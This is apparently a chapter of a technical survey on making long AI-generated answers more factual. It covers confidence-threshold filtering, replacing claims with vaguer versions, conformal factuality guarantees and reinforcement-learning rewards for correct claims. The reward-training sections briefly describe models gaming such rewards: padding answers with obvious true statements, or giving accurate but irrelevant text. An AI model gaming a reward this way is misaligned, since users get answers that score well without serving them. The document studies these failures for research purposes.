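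A confidence threshold of .9 can barely change one model's recall and more than halve another's. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the logs of simulated network intrusions and asked them to report each stage of the attack with a confidence and citations. Coverage was the share of the attacker's actions that the citations supported, out of those that the logs could establish. Removing claims with a confidence below .9 preserved 99.3% of the coverage for GPT-6 Astra, 81.2% for MiniMax-M3 and 46.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the main comparison, which used no threshold, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had almost the same coverage, 30.6% and 30.2%. With the threshold, those figures would fall to about 25% and 14%. A company that replaced MiniMax-M3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and kept the .9 threshold could therefore lose over 40% of its coverage.

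Even with the same model, a threshold can also give lower precision on new material. Huang and colleagues chose their threshold of 1.00 on one set of requirements, where it gave a precision of .667. On two other sets from the same software system, it gave .338. Part of the gap arose because precision before filtering was also lower on those sets, at .187 compared with .288.

Even within one system, the same score can mean different things for different kinds of claim. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (Owolabi, Gupta and Wang, 2026) studied a system that reads a user's content and stores short statements about the person for an AI assistant to use later. The system produced 4,715 candidate statements about 100 invented users. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 77.9% of the statements about values and beliefs as supported by the content, compared with 96.2% of all others. A belief in self-reliance is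 harder to infer from someone's posts than an interest in hiking.

The researchers compared a single threshold for all statements with one applied only to values and beliefs. They chose each threshold to maximise precision while keeping at least 80% of the statements, then tested it on held-out users.

| Policy | Statements kept | Precision | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 92.2% | 85.3% |
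| One threshold for all statements | 81.8% | 93.8% | 70.3% |
| Threshold for values and beliefs only | 80.3% | 96.0% | 83.3% |

The single threshold discarded many well-supported statements with low scores, and recall fell by 15 points while precision rose by less than 2. The targeted threshold gave higher precision and higher recall than the single threshold.

However, confidence may have had little to do with that success. Statements about values and beliefs made up 21.5% of the total. The targeted policy removed only statements of this type, amounting to 19.7% of the total, so it deleted about nine in ten of them. Deleting all of them without using confidence scores would have given a precision of about 96.2%, slightly higher than the policy's. Recall probably held up because few of the reference facts concerned values. The experiment is good evidence that developers should check error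 rates by type of claim, but weaker evidence for using confidence thresholds. The size of the gap also depends on the judge. On a sample of these statements about values, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 84.0% as supported, while GPT-5 rated only 62.4% as supported.

### Turning the survivors back into prose

In the last step, a model rewrites the remaining claims as paragraphs, which can partly undo the earlier steps. The model may leave out claims, change them, or add connecting remarks that have not been scored.

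Goren and colleagues checked 500 rewritten answers from five models, using GPT-5.6 Sol to compare each one with the claims that had gone into it. The rewriting fully preserved 95.6% of the claims, lost details from 2.0%, omitted 2.1% and distorted 0.2%. An average answer had about 49 claims, so the rewriting omitted roughly one claim per answer and distorted one claim in every eleven answers. The labels did not cover claims that the rewriting had added. The researchers also compared the total amount of information before and after rewriting, and the ratio ranged from 95% to 104% depending on the model. This makes large additions unlikely, though omissions could hide small ones.

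One of their published examples shows how a number can change its meaning. An account by gpt-oss-120b of the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak gave 31 confirmed human cases, "including six in Europe". In the version filtered at 90% confidence, there were 31 confirmed cases in Europe. (The edited sentence happens to be the correct one, because the outbreak took place in Germany and Yugoslavia.)

Some claims also depend on others for their meaning. If a filter removes "She moved to Vienna in 1921" and keeps "She met her husband there", the reader no longer knows where "there" is. Goren and colleagues examined 619 claims in ten biographies by gpt-oss-120b and found 114 pairs in which one claim relied on the other for context. In 15 of those pairs, at least one threshold removed the claim that gave the context, or made it vaguer, while leaving the dependent claim unchanged. The result was unclear in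 only 4 of the 15. They suggest that related claims tend to change at similar thresholds because the model rates them in the context of the full answer and so gives them similar scores. But their method replaces many doubtful claims with vaguer ones, and a filter that only deletes claims might leave more of the remaining ones unclear.

The remaining sentences can also be clear but misleading. Qwen3-30B Thinking wrote that the Ice Bucket Challenge, a 2014 charity campaign, generated $115 million in eight weeks and "an additional $2.8 million during the 2010s". Filtering at 90% removed the $115 million figure and left a statement that the campaign generated $2.8 million in the 2010s. The $115 million figure was correct, so a reader of the filtered answer would underestimate the total by a factor of about 40. Yet the same filtering reduced the measured share of unsupported claims in the answer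 from 55% to 35%. Precision is calculated by checking each claim separately, so it cannot detect this kind of damage.

### Asking for a shorter answer

The easiest way to get fewer claims is to ask the model for fewer, which requires no scoring, splitting or rewriting. This improves precision only if the model tends to leave out the claims it would have got wrong. Deleting claims at random leaves expected precision unchanged, as in the row of the table with an AUROC of .50.

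Some evidence suggests that models do this. The 2023 biographies became less accurate towards the end, so stopping early would have avoided some of the errors. DeepSeek Flash also made few errors when Meyer and colleagues asked it for only five claims per person. Neither result compares a short answer with a long one filtered to the same length, which would be the fair test.

A length limit also doesn't account for how much the model knows. Ten sentences may leave out much that the model could correctly report about Marie Curie, but be too many for a little-known chemist. With a threshold, the length adjusts to the subject, since more claims pass the threshold on familiar subjects. Writing the threshold into the prompt may not achieve this. Goren and colleagues told two gpt-oss models to include only information they were at least 10%, 50% or 90% confident about, and found no consistent trade-off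 between errors and detail.

### Pooling several answers before filtering

Filtering cannot add a missing fact, so one way to raise the maximum possible recall is to start with more claims. In *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024) sampled 50 answers to each question and split them into sentences, which they used in place of atomic claims to save compute. They grouped sentences with similar meanings and discarded the groups with too few members. The model then merged the longest sentence from each remaining group into a new answer. Group size works like the agreement score described earlier, except that a claim can enter the final answer from any of the 50 samples.

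The experimenters tested ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, both long out of date. They used questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct short answers, and ELI5, a set of how and why questions from Reddit. The table gives recall, measured as the percentage of reference answers or claims that the responses contained.

| Method | ChatGPT, ASQA | ChatGPT, ELI5 | Llama 2, ASQA | Llama 2, ELI5 |
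|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 37.1 | 18.7 | 28.7 | 14.0 |
| One answer, filtered by agreement | 36.2 | 18.2 | 28.5 | 13.7 |
| 50 answers, pooled and filtered | 44.1 | 21.4 | 38.8 | 19.4 |

Filtering a single answer lowered recall slightly, but pooling raised it in all four cases. The gain seems to come from pooling rather than the particular filter. When Thirukovalluru and colleagues filtered claims by checking them against Wikipedia instead of by agreement, ChatGPT's recall on ASQA was about the same, at 45.0.

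These figures don't measure precision, since extra false statements would not lower either measure of recall. The pooled answers were also much longer, at about 101 words on ASQA compared with 56 for a single ChatGPT answer. For these two datasets, the researchers chose the minimum group size to fit the selected sentences into the models' context windows, and did not tune it for accuracy. Pooling is best seen as a way to give the filter better material, and a user who wants high precision still needs a strict threshold afterwards.

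### Replacing a claim with a vaguer one

Deleting a claim because the model has low confidence in one detail can also remove information in which it has high confidence. Suppose an answer says "police arrested two demonstrators", which has a confidence of .4, while "police arrested several demonstrators" would score .95. At a threshold of .8, a filter would delete the claim, and the reader wouldn't learn of the arrests. Replacing it with the vaguer claim would lose only the exact number.

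If the original claim logically implies the substitute, the substitute must be at least as likely to be true:

$$c \Rightarrow c' \quad\text{implies}\quad P(c') \ge P(c) .$$

"Several" is slightly risky by this standard, because many readers take it to mean at least three. "Police arrested demonstrators" follows from either version.

Goren and colleagues built a procedure, selective abstraction, around this idea. The model rates every claim in its answer. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a series of increasingly vague versions, so that an exact date of birth might become a month, then a year, then a century. The last option is always to leave the claim out. The model rates each version, and the system picks the most specific one that clears the threshold. The model then rewrites the selected claims as prose.

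Counting surviving claims is no longer enough to measure what the reader loses, because a vague claim counts as much as a precise one. A system could reach almost perfect precision by reducing every biography to "she was a person". Goren and colleagues therefore measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows down the possibilities. If E is the set of all entities of the relevant type and $E_c$ is the subset that fits the claim,

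$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |E_c|}{\log |E|} .$$

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" carries about .39 units of information and "born in England" about .28. Replacing "London" with "England" keeps around 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none. This measure is only a rough proxy for what a reader would miss. When an AI annotator with web access estimated the same counts, its information values were within .05 of those from Wikidata in only about half of 500 cases.

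The experiment covered 183 biographies and 76 LongFact questions, with answers from GPT-5.2, two gpt-oss models and two Qwen3 models. For each method, the researchers plotted the share of unsupported claims against the information kept and measured the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better. Replacing claims gave a smaller area than deleting them for every model on both datasets. The average reduction was 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact, and the largest was 36%, for GPT-5.2's biographies. Only part of this reduction comes from the series of substitutes. Asking the model to revise each low-scoring claim, by cutting whatever it was unsure of or making it less specific, came within 7% to 8% of the full method on average, and was slightly better for gpt-oss-120b on biographies.

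In a test on ten biographies, the procedure increased gpt-oss-120b's time per answer from 109 to 281 seconds, even with the substitutes for different claims generated in parallel. At a threshold of 80, the share of unsupported claims fell from 81% to 64%, and the answers kept about 76% of their information. The error rates are high partly because the checker counted every claim without support in Wikipedia as an error.

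Readers may not want a vaguer answer, even when it is more accurate. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of answers, GPT-5.6 Sol judged the version with substitutes more useful in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A human annotator agreed with the verdict on 25 of 30 pairs. The results differed sharply between models: the version with substitutes won 18 of 20 comparisons and lost none for gpt-oss-120b, but won 3 and lost 12 for GPT-5.2. In many of those losses, the judges found the two answers about equally correct and preferred the more detailed one. GPT-5.2 made far fewer errors to begin with, and its successors may make fewer still, so a threshold that improves a weak model's answers can make a strong model's answers worse.

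## Choosing a threshold that carries a guarantee

Because most confidence scores are poorly calibrated, developers often choose τ using answers in which someone has already checked every claim. They decide what error rate to accept, then find the threshold that meets it on those answers. Conformal filtering is a version of this procedure with a mathematical guarantee. It builds on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that limits a model's error rate without assumptions about how the model works.

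*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach et al., 2024) used conformal methods to identify individually correct phrases and sentences in sampled answers. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapted the idea to filter a single long answer, and most later work starts from this version.

### From labelled answers to a threshold

The developer begins with n labelled answers, known as the calibration set. For each answer i, they find $r_i$, the lowest threshold that leaves no false claim. This is just above the score of the answer's highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if the answer contains no false claims. They then sort the n values and set τ to the k-th smallest, where

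$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil ,$$

α is the error rate they will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose nine calibration answers have thresholds of .20, .35, .40, .55, .60, .70, .80, .90 and .97.

| Accepted error rate α | (n + 1)(1 − α) | k | Threshold τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 8 | .90 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | .97 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 10 | none: return nothing |

To see why this works, add a new answer with its own lowest safe threshold, $r_{\text{new}}$. If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, $r_{\text{new}}$ is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being below the eighth-smallest calibration threshold, .90. Whenever it is, a filter set at .90 removes every false claim from the new answer. In general,

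$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{every kept claim is correct}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Nine labelled answers aren't enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, because there is a 1 in 10 chance that a new answer needs a higher threshold than all nine. Guaranteeing 5% requires at least 19 labelled answers, and guaranteeing 1% requires at least 99.

The guarantee holds whatever the quality of the scores. If they were random, though, false claims would often rank near the top, so τ would be very high and the filter would delete almost everything. The guarantee also requires accurate labels, because a verifier that accepts false claims in the calibration set will make τ too low.

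### What the guarantee covers

Setting α to 10% guarantees that at least 90% of filtered answers will contain no false claims, averaged over questions similar to those in the calibration set. A filter can meet this guarantee overall and still fail much more often on one subject than on another.

The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. The developer draws only one set and keeps using the resulting threshold, whose true success rate may be well above or below the target. At a target error rate of 20%, the success rate has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points with nine labelled answers and just over 1 point with 1,000. Mohri and Hashimoto split sets of 50 answers in half 1,000 times, choosing the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The measured success rate had a standard deviation of about 9 points.

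Requiring every claim to be correct is a strict standard for a long answer, because even rare errors add up. If an answer has 25 independent claims and each is 98% reliable, all of them are correct only about 60% of the time. Getting 90% of such answers free of error would require each claim to be 99.6% reliable. Real errors tend to cluster in answers about obscure subjects, so more of the other answers are free of error, but the standard is still far stricter than a precision of 90%. One false claim with a high score is enough to raise an answer's $r_i$, however well the model scored the other 24.

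The ten-claim answer from the first section has a false claim that scores .90. A threshold of .90 keeps that claim, so this answer would be one of the failures that a 20% error rate allows. A threshold of .97 keeps only the claim that scores .99, and the answer loses five of its six correct claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write biographies, answer questions that people had typed into Google, and solve mathematics problems. They labelled 50 answers of each kind by hand and scored each claim by its agreement with five further samples. Filtering raised the share of biographies without a false claim from under a third to about 80%, and kept around half of the claims. For the Google questions, it raised the share of answers without a false claim by about 15 points and removed a quarter of the claims. These results come from few answers and from a model that is now nearly three years out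 of date.

Filtering removed every claim from one biography, of a Colombian high jumper, leaving only an expression of uncertainty and a recommendation to use a search engine. This counts as a success because an answer that makes no claims can't contain a false one.

### Empty answers

A system could meet a 95% target by deleting everything from 95% of its answers and nothing from the other 5%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, argue that the usual success rate therefore hides how useful the answers are. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model receives reference documents along with the question, and they propose four other measures:

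- The non-empty rate is the share of answers that keep at least one claim.
- Non-vacuous empirical factuality is the usual success rate, calculated only over non-empty answers.
- Sufficient correctness is the share of answers with enough correct information to answer the question.
- Conditional sufficient correctness is the same share among answers that were sufficient before filtering. It separates the damage done by the filter from gaps in the original answer.

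Of these, sufficient correctness is the closest to factual recall, but it rates each answer only yes or no, so it suits questions with a definite answer better than requests for a biography. At high targets, the filter kept few correct claims with any of the scoring methods that Chen and colleagues tested.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, September 2026) describes a system that searches Wikipedia up to three times, using what it has found to write the next query. GPT-4o-mini then answers from the collected documents. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, 97.20% of filtered answers passed at a 95% target, but only 10.80% of the filtered answers had any content left.

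The paper counts empty answers as passing, so the other 89.20% passed automatically. The pass rate among the answers that a reader could actually read was

$$\frac{97.20-89.20}{10.80}=\frac{8.00}{10.80}\approx 74\% .$$

Rehman and Yeh report 78.48%, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. Their figure probably differs from the one above because they calculated the rate within each split before averaging, whereas the calculation above pools all the splits. By either method, the rate among answers that survived filtering at a 95% target was far below 95%. Without filtering, between 55.60% and 76.03% of answers passed across the study's six combinations of model and dataset.

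The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini at three targets, with the paper's own pass rates for non-empty answers.

| Target | HotpotQA: non-empty | Of these, passed | Natural Questions: non-empty | Of these, passed | TriviaQA: non-empty | Of these, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79.8% | 76.9% | 64.6% | 70.3% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| 90% | 51.8% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 73.9% | 78.0% | 89.5% |
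| 95% | 10.8% | 78.5% | 9.7% | 71.7% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

On TriviaQA, the filter works roughly as a user would hope. On the other two datasets, raising the target from 90% to 95% removed most of the remaining answers, and the ones left were slightly worse as a set. The scoring method may be responsible. It multiplies a document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim. A claim with one wrong date can closely resemble the document that contradicts it, so some false claims will be among the highest-scoring.

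The study is small, with 60 questions per dataset and 30 calibration answers in each split. At a 95% target, k is 30, so τ is the highest of the 30 thresholds and depends on a single answer. On average, only about three of the 30 HotpotQA test answers were non-empty. The rate was also low without repeated searching. With Llama 3.1 8B and a single search, 21% of HotpotQA answers were non-empty at the same target.

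### Weaker targets that keep more text

Developers can keep more of each answer by tolerating some errors. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a version in which an answer passes if at least a set share of its claims is correct, such as 70% for biographies. The filter removed fewer claims, but Mohri and Hashimoto describe the gains as small.

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) allowed up to three false claims in each biography because its scores were too weakly related to the truth to support a useful guarantee of no errors. Three errors may not matter in a list of holiday suggestions, but in a biography with ten claims they would mean a precision of 70%.

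*Conformal Policy Control* limits the average share of kept claims that are false. For the answer with 25 claims that are each 98% reliable, the expected share is 2%, so it would meet a 10% limit even though it has a 40% chance of containing at least one error.

This target needs a different proof, because the share of false claims can rise when τ rises, as it did in the ten-claim answer between .80 and .88. The method therefore looks for the lowest τ at which every threshold τ′ from there upwards satisfies

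$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(\tau')\Big)\le\alpha ,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of false claims left in labelled answer i. The extra 1 stands for an imaginary answer that contains nothing but errors. With nine labelled answers and α at 10%, the inequality holds only if none of the nine has any false claims left. With 99 answers, the average share can be as high as 9.1%.

The theorem also adds some slack to the target. This slack is small only if the share of false claims changes smoothly with τ and replacing one labelled answer hardly moves τ. Smoothness is doubtful for a plain filter, because the share in any one answer jumps whenever a claim crosses the threshold. In experiments on medical answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo, however, the method kept the average share of false claims at or below every target tested and retained at least as many correct claims as two alternatives.

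### Different thresholds for different questions

A single threshold can meet its target on some subjects and miss it on others. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) calibrated one threshold for eight kinds of subject, using answers from Gemma 3 12B. The target was for 80% of answers to contain no false claims, but the share was 87.7% for films and 65.1% for artworks.

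The simplest remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, which brought those two figures to 80.2% and 80.0%. The developer has to define the groups in advance and know which one each new question belongs to. Each group also needs its own labelled answers, so eight groups with a 5% error rate need at least 152 labelled answers in total.

Cherian and colleagues instead fit a formula that predicts the threshold from features of the question and answer. If the features include membership in certain groups, the guarantee holds within each of those groups, even if the groups overlap. They tested the method on 8,516 biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with how many people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. The fitted thresholds brought the error rate close to the target at every level of popularity by keeping more claims about well-known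 people and fewer about obscure ones.

Their method can also vary the guaranteed probability that an answer contains no false claims. For example, a 90% guarantee removed nearly all of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine, but a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The method sets the guarantee for each question so that at least 70% of the claims remain, and on the medical questions the guarantees ranged from about 50% to 85%. They were well calibrated, and about 75% of the answers with a guarantee of around 75% had no false claims. This gives readers an accurate warning, but a hospital that needs 90% for every answer can't use one with a 63% guarantee.

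Cherian and colleagues also improved the scores by combining four existing ones, with weights that the system learned by maximising the number of claims it could keep. At a fixed 90% target, the average share of claims kept rose from 24% to 39%.

Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, change the filtering rule itself. They sort an answer's claims from the highest score to the lowest and keep adding claims for as long as the product of their scores is at least τ:

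$$p_{(1)}\,p_{(2)}\cdots p_{(k)}\ge\tau .$$

If the scores were true probabilities and the claims were independent, this product would be the probability that every kept claim is correct. Suppose 25 claims all score .98. A plain threshold must keep all of them or none, while the product rule with τ at .80 keeps 11. Noh and colleagues still choose τ from labelled answers, separately for each group, so the guarantee holds even if the scores aren't true probabilities.

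They compared the share of claims that three methods kept. Their own method used a weighted average of ratings from three language models as its score.

| Target | Medical: single threshold | Medical: fitted thresholds | Medical: product rule | Biographies: single threshold | Biographies: fitted thresholds | Biographies: product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
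| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% | 1% | 6% | 13% |

The product rule kept the most claims in every row, and its success rates were close to the targets in nearly all groups. However, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rule, because the method with fitted thresholds also used different scores, based on repeated sampling rather than ratings from three models. The figures for simple baselines also vary greatly between papers. Cherian and colleagues kept 24% of medical claims at a 90% target with a plain agreement score, while the single-threshold baseline here kept 2%. Even the best method kept only about an eighth of the biography claims at a 95% target.

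Rubashevskii and colleagues train a small neural network to predict, from a question's wording, how strict its threshold should be, without using groups. They use the prediction to rescale the claim scores, then calibrate one threshold for all the rescaled scores. For Gemma 3 12B, the average gap between a category's success rate and the 80% target fell from 6.45 points to 0.85. The theorem guarantees the target only on average over all questions, and the more even success rates across categories are an experimental result.

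The adjustment recovered almost no text. The filter removed 82.2% of correct claims from Mistral 7B's answers before the adjustment and 82.0% after it. The adjustment mostly moved deletions from subjects where the old threshold had been too strict to subjects where it had been too lenient. The scores came from token probabilities, which rank claims in long answers poorly, and no threshold can correct a poor ranking.

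### Scores that come from reading a reference

If the system has a document that covers the question, it can score a claim by checking whether the document supports it. Chen and colleagues tested this with small natural language inference models, which the agreement method also uses to compare sampled answers. The best version compared each claim with the whole document. On biographies, it matched or beat language models that rated each claim using the same document.

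A larger rating model did not reliably help. Within the Qwen3 family, filtering with a 0.6-billion-parameter model left as many sufficient answers as filtering with a 32-billion-parameter one. Showing the rating model the reference helped more consistently, as did asking it for a number instead of a yes or no and averaging several ratings.

The small models also use much less compute than gpt-oss-20b, though the size of the saving depends on the comparison. The paper reports a more than 100-fold reduction, but its estimates for processing 2,000 tokens are 1.44 × 10¹³ operations for gpt-oss-20b and 4.9 × 10¹¹ for the small model, a ratio of about 29. Averaging five ratings per claim, as some of the experiments did, would raise the ratio to about 147.

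These experiments assume that the system has already found a document sufficient to answer the question. If a search returns the wrong page, this kind of scorer will give low scores to true claims that the page doesn't mention. It also can't help with answers that a model writes from memory when there is no document to check them against.

### When new questions differ from the labelled ones

The proof requires new answers to resemble the calibration set, and a change of model or users can break this condition. Chen and colleagues used the GPT-4 claims labelled by Mohri and Hashimoto to choose thresholds for Qwen3-4B's answers. The success rate often fell below the target, especially at high targets and on mathematics problems. Some reference-based scores met the target, but only by deleting many more correct claims, and they were less reliable on answers from other models. A company that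 replaces its model therefore needs to label new answers and choose the threshold again.

In a harsher test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims in each test answer with plausible falsehoods. GPT-5 nano wrote the falsehoods, and the researchers used only those that the model accepted as something it might have produced itself. Success rates dropped sharply as the number of planted claims grew. Also adding planted claims to the calibration answers restored the success rate, if they were at least as common there as in the test answers. But the non-empty rate then fell steeply, which suggests that the scores did not separate planted claims from true ones. The test is closer to a deliberate attack than to an ordinary change in questions, because the researchers selected falsehoods that deceived a model.

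Noh and colleagues tested a milder shift, with mostly easy medical questions in the calibration set and mostly hard ones in the test set. At a 90% target, the success rate in the group with a medium risk of false claims fell to 82%. They then estimated how much more common each kind of question was in the test set than in the calibration set, and resampled the labelled answers to match. This correction requires a sample of the new questions but no new labels. It raised the success rate to 94%, but the share of claims kept in that group fell from 55% to 27%. At an 80% target, two of the three risk groups had success rates of only about 75% after the same correction.

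## How a penalty in training decides which claims a model makes

A filter can only remove claims the model has already made, so training limits how good the filtered answer can be. Some developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model which claims to make. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the higher-scoring answers more probable. Over thousands of questions, the model drifts towards whatever earns a high score, including behaviour the developers never meant to reward. To limit this drift, developers often also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new probabilities.

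### When a claim is worth making

If each correct claim earned one point and false ones cost nothing, the model would do best by claiming as much as possible. Liu and Wang therefore charge a fixed amount ε for every claim, correct or not:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \varepsilon)$$

A correct claim earns 1 − ε and a false one loses ε. If a claim has probability q of being correct, its average contribution is

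$$q(1-\varepsilon) - (1-q)\,\varepsilon = q - \varepsilon .$$

An ideal model, which knows q and maximises its expected reward, makes the claim only if q is greater than ε. In Liu and Wang's main setting, ε = 0.6, so the model would include a birthplace with a 70% chance of being right and leave out one with a 50% chance.

Many other researchers give one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of λ for an error. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, show that answering then earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, which is positive when

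$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} .$$

This is the same rule with the rewards rescaled. Dividing 1 − ε and −ε by 1 − ε gives 1 and −ε/(1 − ε), so λ = ε/(1 − ε).

| Cost per claim ε | .2 | .5 | .6 | .8 | .9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent error penalty λ | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 9 |

At ε = 0.6, one false claim cancels the reward for 1.5 correct ones. Chow's 1970 rule for rejecting uncertain items has the same form, with his t equal to 1 − ε.

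He and colleagues caution that this threshold describes ideal behaviour and does not guarantee that a trained model will follow it, since the model's estimates of q may be wrong. Their method varies the penalty with a target stated in the prompt. In long answers, one false claim can also lead to others, so the first error can result in a total penalty far greater than ε.

The reward also encourages padding. At ε = 0.6, ten obvious statements earn four points even if nobody wanted to know them. Liu and Wang guard against this by giving the whole answer −1 if it breaks the required format or scores too low on any of three automated checks:

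- Relevance requires the claims to address the question.
- Verifiability requires each claim to make sense and be checkable without the rest of the answer. One model's claim that "the series starts with the first three elements in the periodic table" fails because it doesn't identify the series.
- Faithfulness requires the claims to match the reasoning that the model wrote before them.

Without such checks, an empty answer would score 0, which is better than any answer whose claims are mostly doubtful. With them, an empty answer would presumably fail the relevance check and score −1. But ten false claims would score −6, so on a subject where the model is often wrong, an answer that fails the checks can still score higher than one that passes them.

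### The ten claims under three penalties

In the ten-claim example, which answer scores best depends on ε. The table gives the scores for the full answer and the two filtered versions, which keep five and three claims.

| Version | Correct claims | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.6 | ε = 1.0 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 6 | 4.0 | 0 | −4 | .60 |
| Five claims (τ = .80) | 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −1 | .80 |
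| Three claims (τ = .92) | 3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.00 |

The full answer scores highest when ε is below .4, the five-claim version when ε is between .4 and .5, and the three-claim version when ε is above .5. At ε = 1.0, even a correct claim adds nothing to the score, so a perfect three-claim answer scores the same as an empty one would without the checks.

Rewarding precision alone also favours the shortest version in the table, but for a different reason. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if the claim is more likely to be correct than the existing claims are on average. A claim with an 85% chance of being correct therefore improves a biography with a precision of 70% and lowers the expected precision of one at 95%. Removing the weakest claims raises the average that the remaining claims must meet, so the reward favours cutting until only the safest claim is left. A fixed ε sets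 the same threshold for every answer, but only if the reward sums z − ε over the answer's claims. Averaging z − ε gives precision minus ε, and subtracting the same constant from every score doesn't change which answer scores highest.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes an even stricter reward. A verifier compares the answer with retrieved documents and scores it 1 if the documents support everything in it and 0 otherwise. The three-claim version would score 1 and the others 0. This reward gives the model no incentive to add claims, because an extra claim can never raise the probability that the whole answer is correct.

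The method relies on the KL charge to preserve detail. If β is the weight of that charge, the ideal trained model gives answer y a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{original}}(y)\; e^{\,r(y)/\beta} ,$$

where r is the reward. Every answer that contains an error loses probability by the same factor relative to the error-free ones. A long error-free answer keeps its original odds against a short error-free one. But long answers contain errors more often, so the model will still tend to write shorter answers than before.

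### What training leaves for the filter

Suppose the confidence scores in the example are the exact probabilities that the claims are correct. An ideal model trained with ε = 0.6 would leave out claims 8, 9 and 10, and would gain nothing on average by including claim 7, whose probability is exactly .60. If it leaves out claim 7 too, any τ up to .70 gives the same answer. In general, the reader sees a claim only if its probability is above ε and at least τ, so setting τ below ε has no effect.

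But claim 8 was correct, and losing it lowers the highest possible recall from 6/12 to 5/12. A historian looking for leads to check might accept claims with even odds of being correct, but lowering τ can't recover a claim the model never made.

If the scores were perfect, this would favour training with a low ε and leaving the rest to the filter, because a filter could reproduce the effect of any penalty. But real scores are imperfect, and training on the verifier's labels may teach a model to avoid kinds of errors that its scores miss. A trained model also has no sharp cutoff at ε, so Liu and Wang trained models at several values of ε and filtered each model's answers at several thresholds.

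### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Training can also replace false claims with correct ones, which no filter can do. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, attempted this with a reward of three parts. (This group, mostly at Meta, is not the one that studied empty answers.) For an answer with T claims, of which the verifier supports F,

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + a\,\log(1+F) + b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}] .$$

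The first part is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The 1 in the denominator of F/(T + 1) prevents division by zero and also gives the model some reason to write more than one claim. If the confidences in the ten-claim example were exact, expected precision would be highest for an answer with only claim 1, while expected F/(T + 1) would be highest for an answer with claims 1 to 5. In answers with dozens of claims, the 1 makes almost no difference.

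The third part guards against answers that are accurate and detailed but irrelevant. In an early experiment, someone asked the model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, offered to say more about immigration law, and then gave many correct facts about it. In the extreme, a model could answer every question with the same accurate encyclopedia article. To prevent this, the original Llama 3.1 8B compares each new answer with one of its own. In most of the runs that used this part, b was 0.1, so winning the comparison was worth as much as ten percentage points of precision.

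The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of these parts and tested it on six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
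| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (a = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues had warned that rewarding precision alone would shorten answers, but here it increased the number of supported claims and lowered the win rate. Adding the detail reward improved both precision and the number of supported claims but lowered the win rate further, because the model added true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Judged on those two factual measures alone, this model would have seemed the best of the smaller-weight models.

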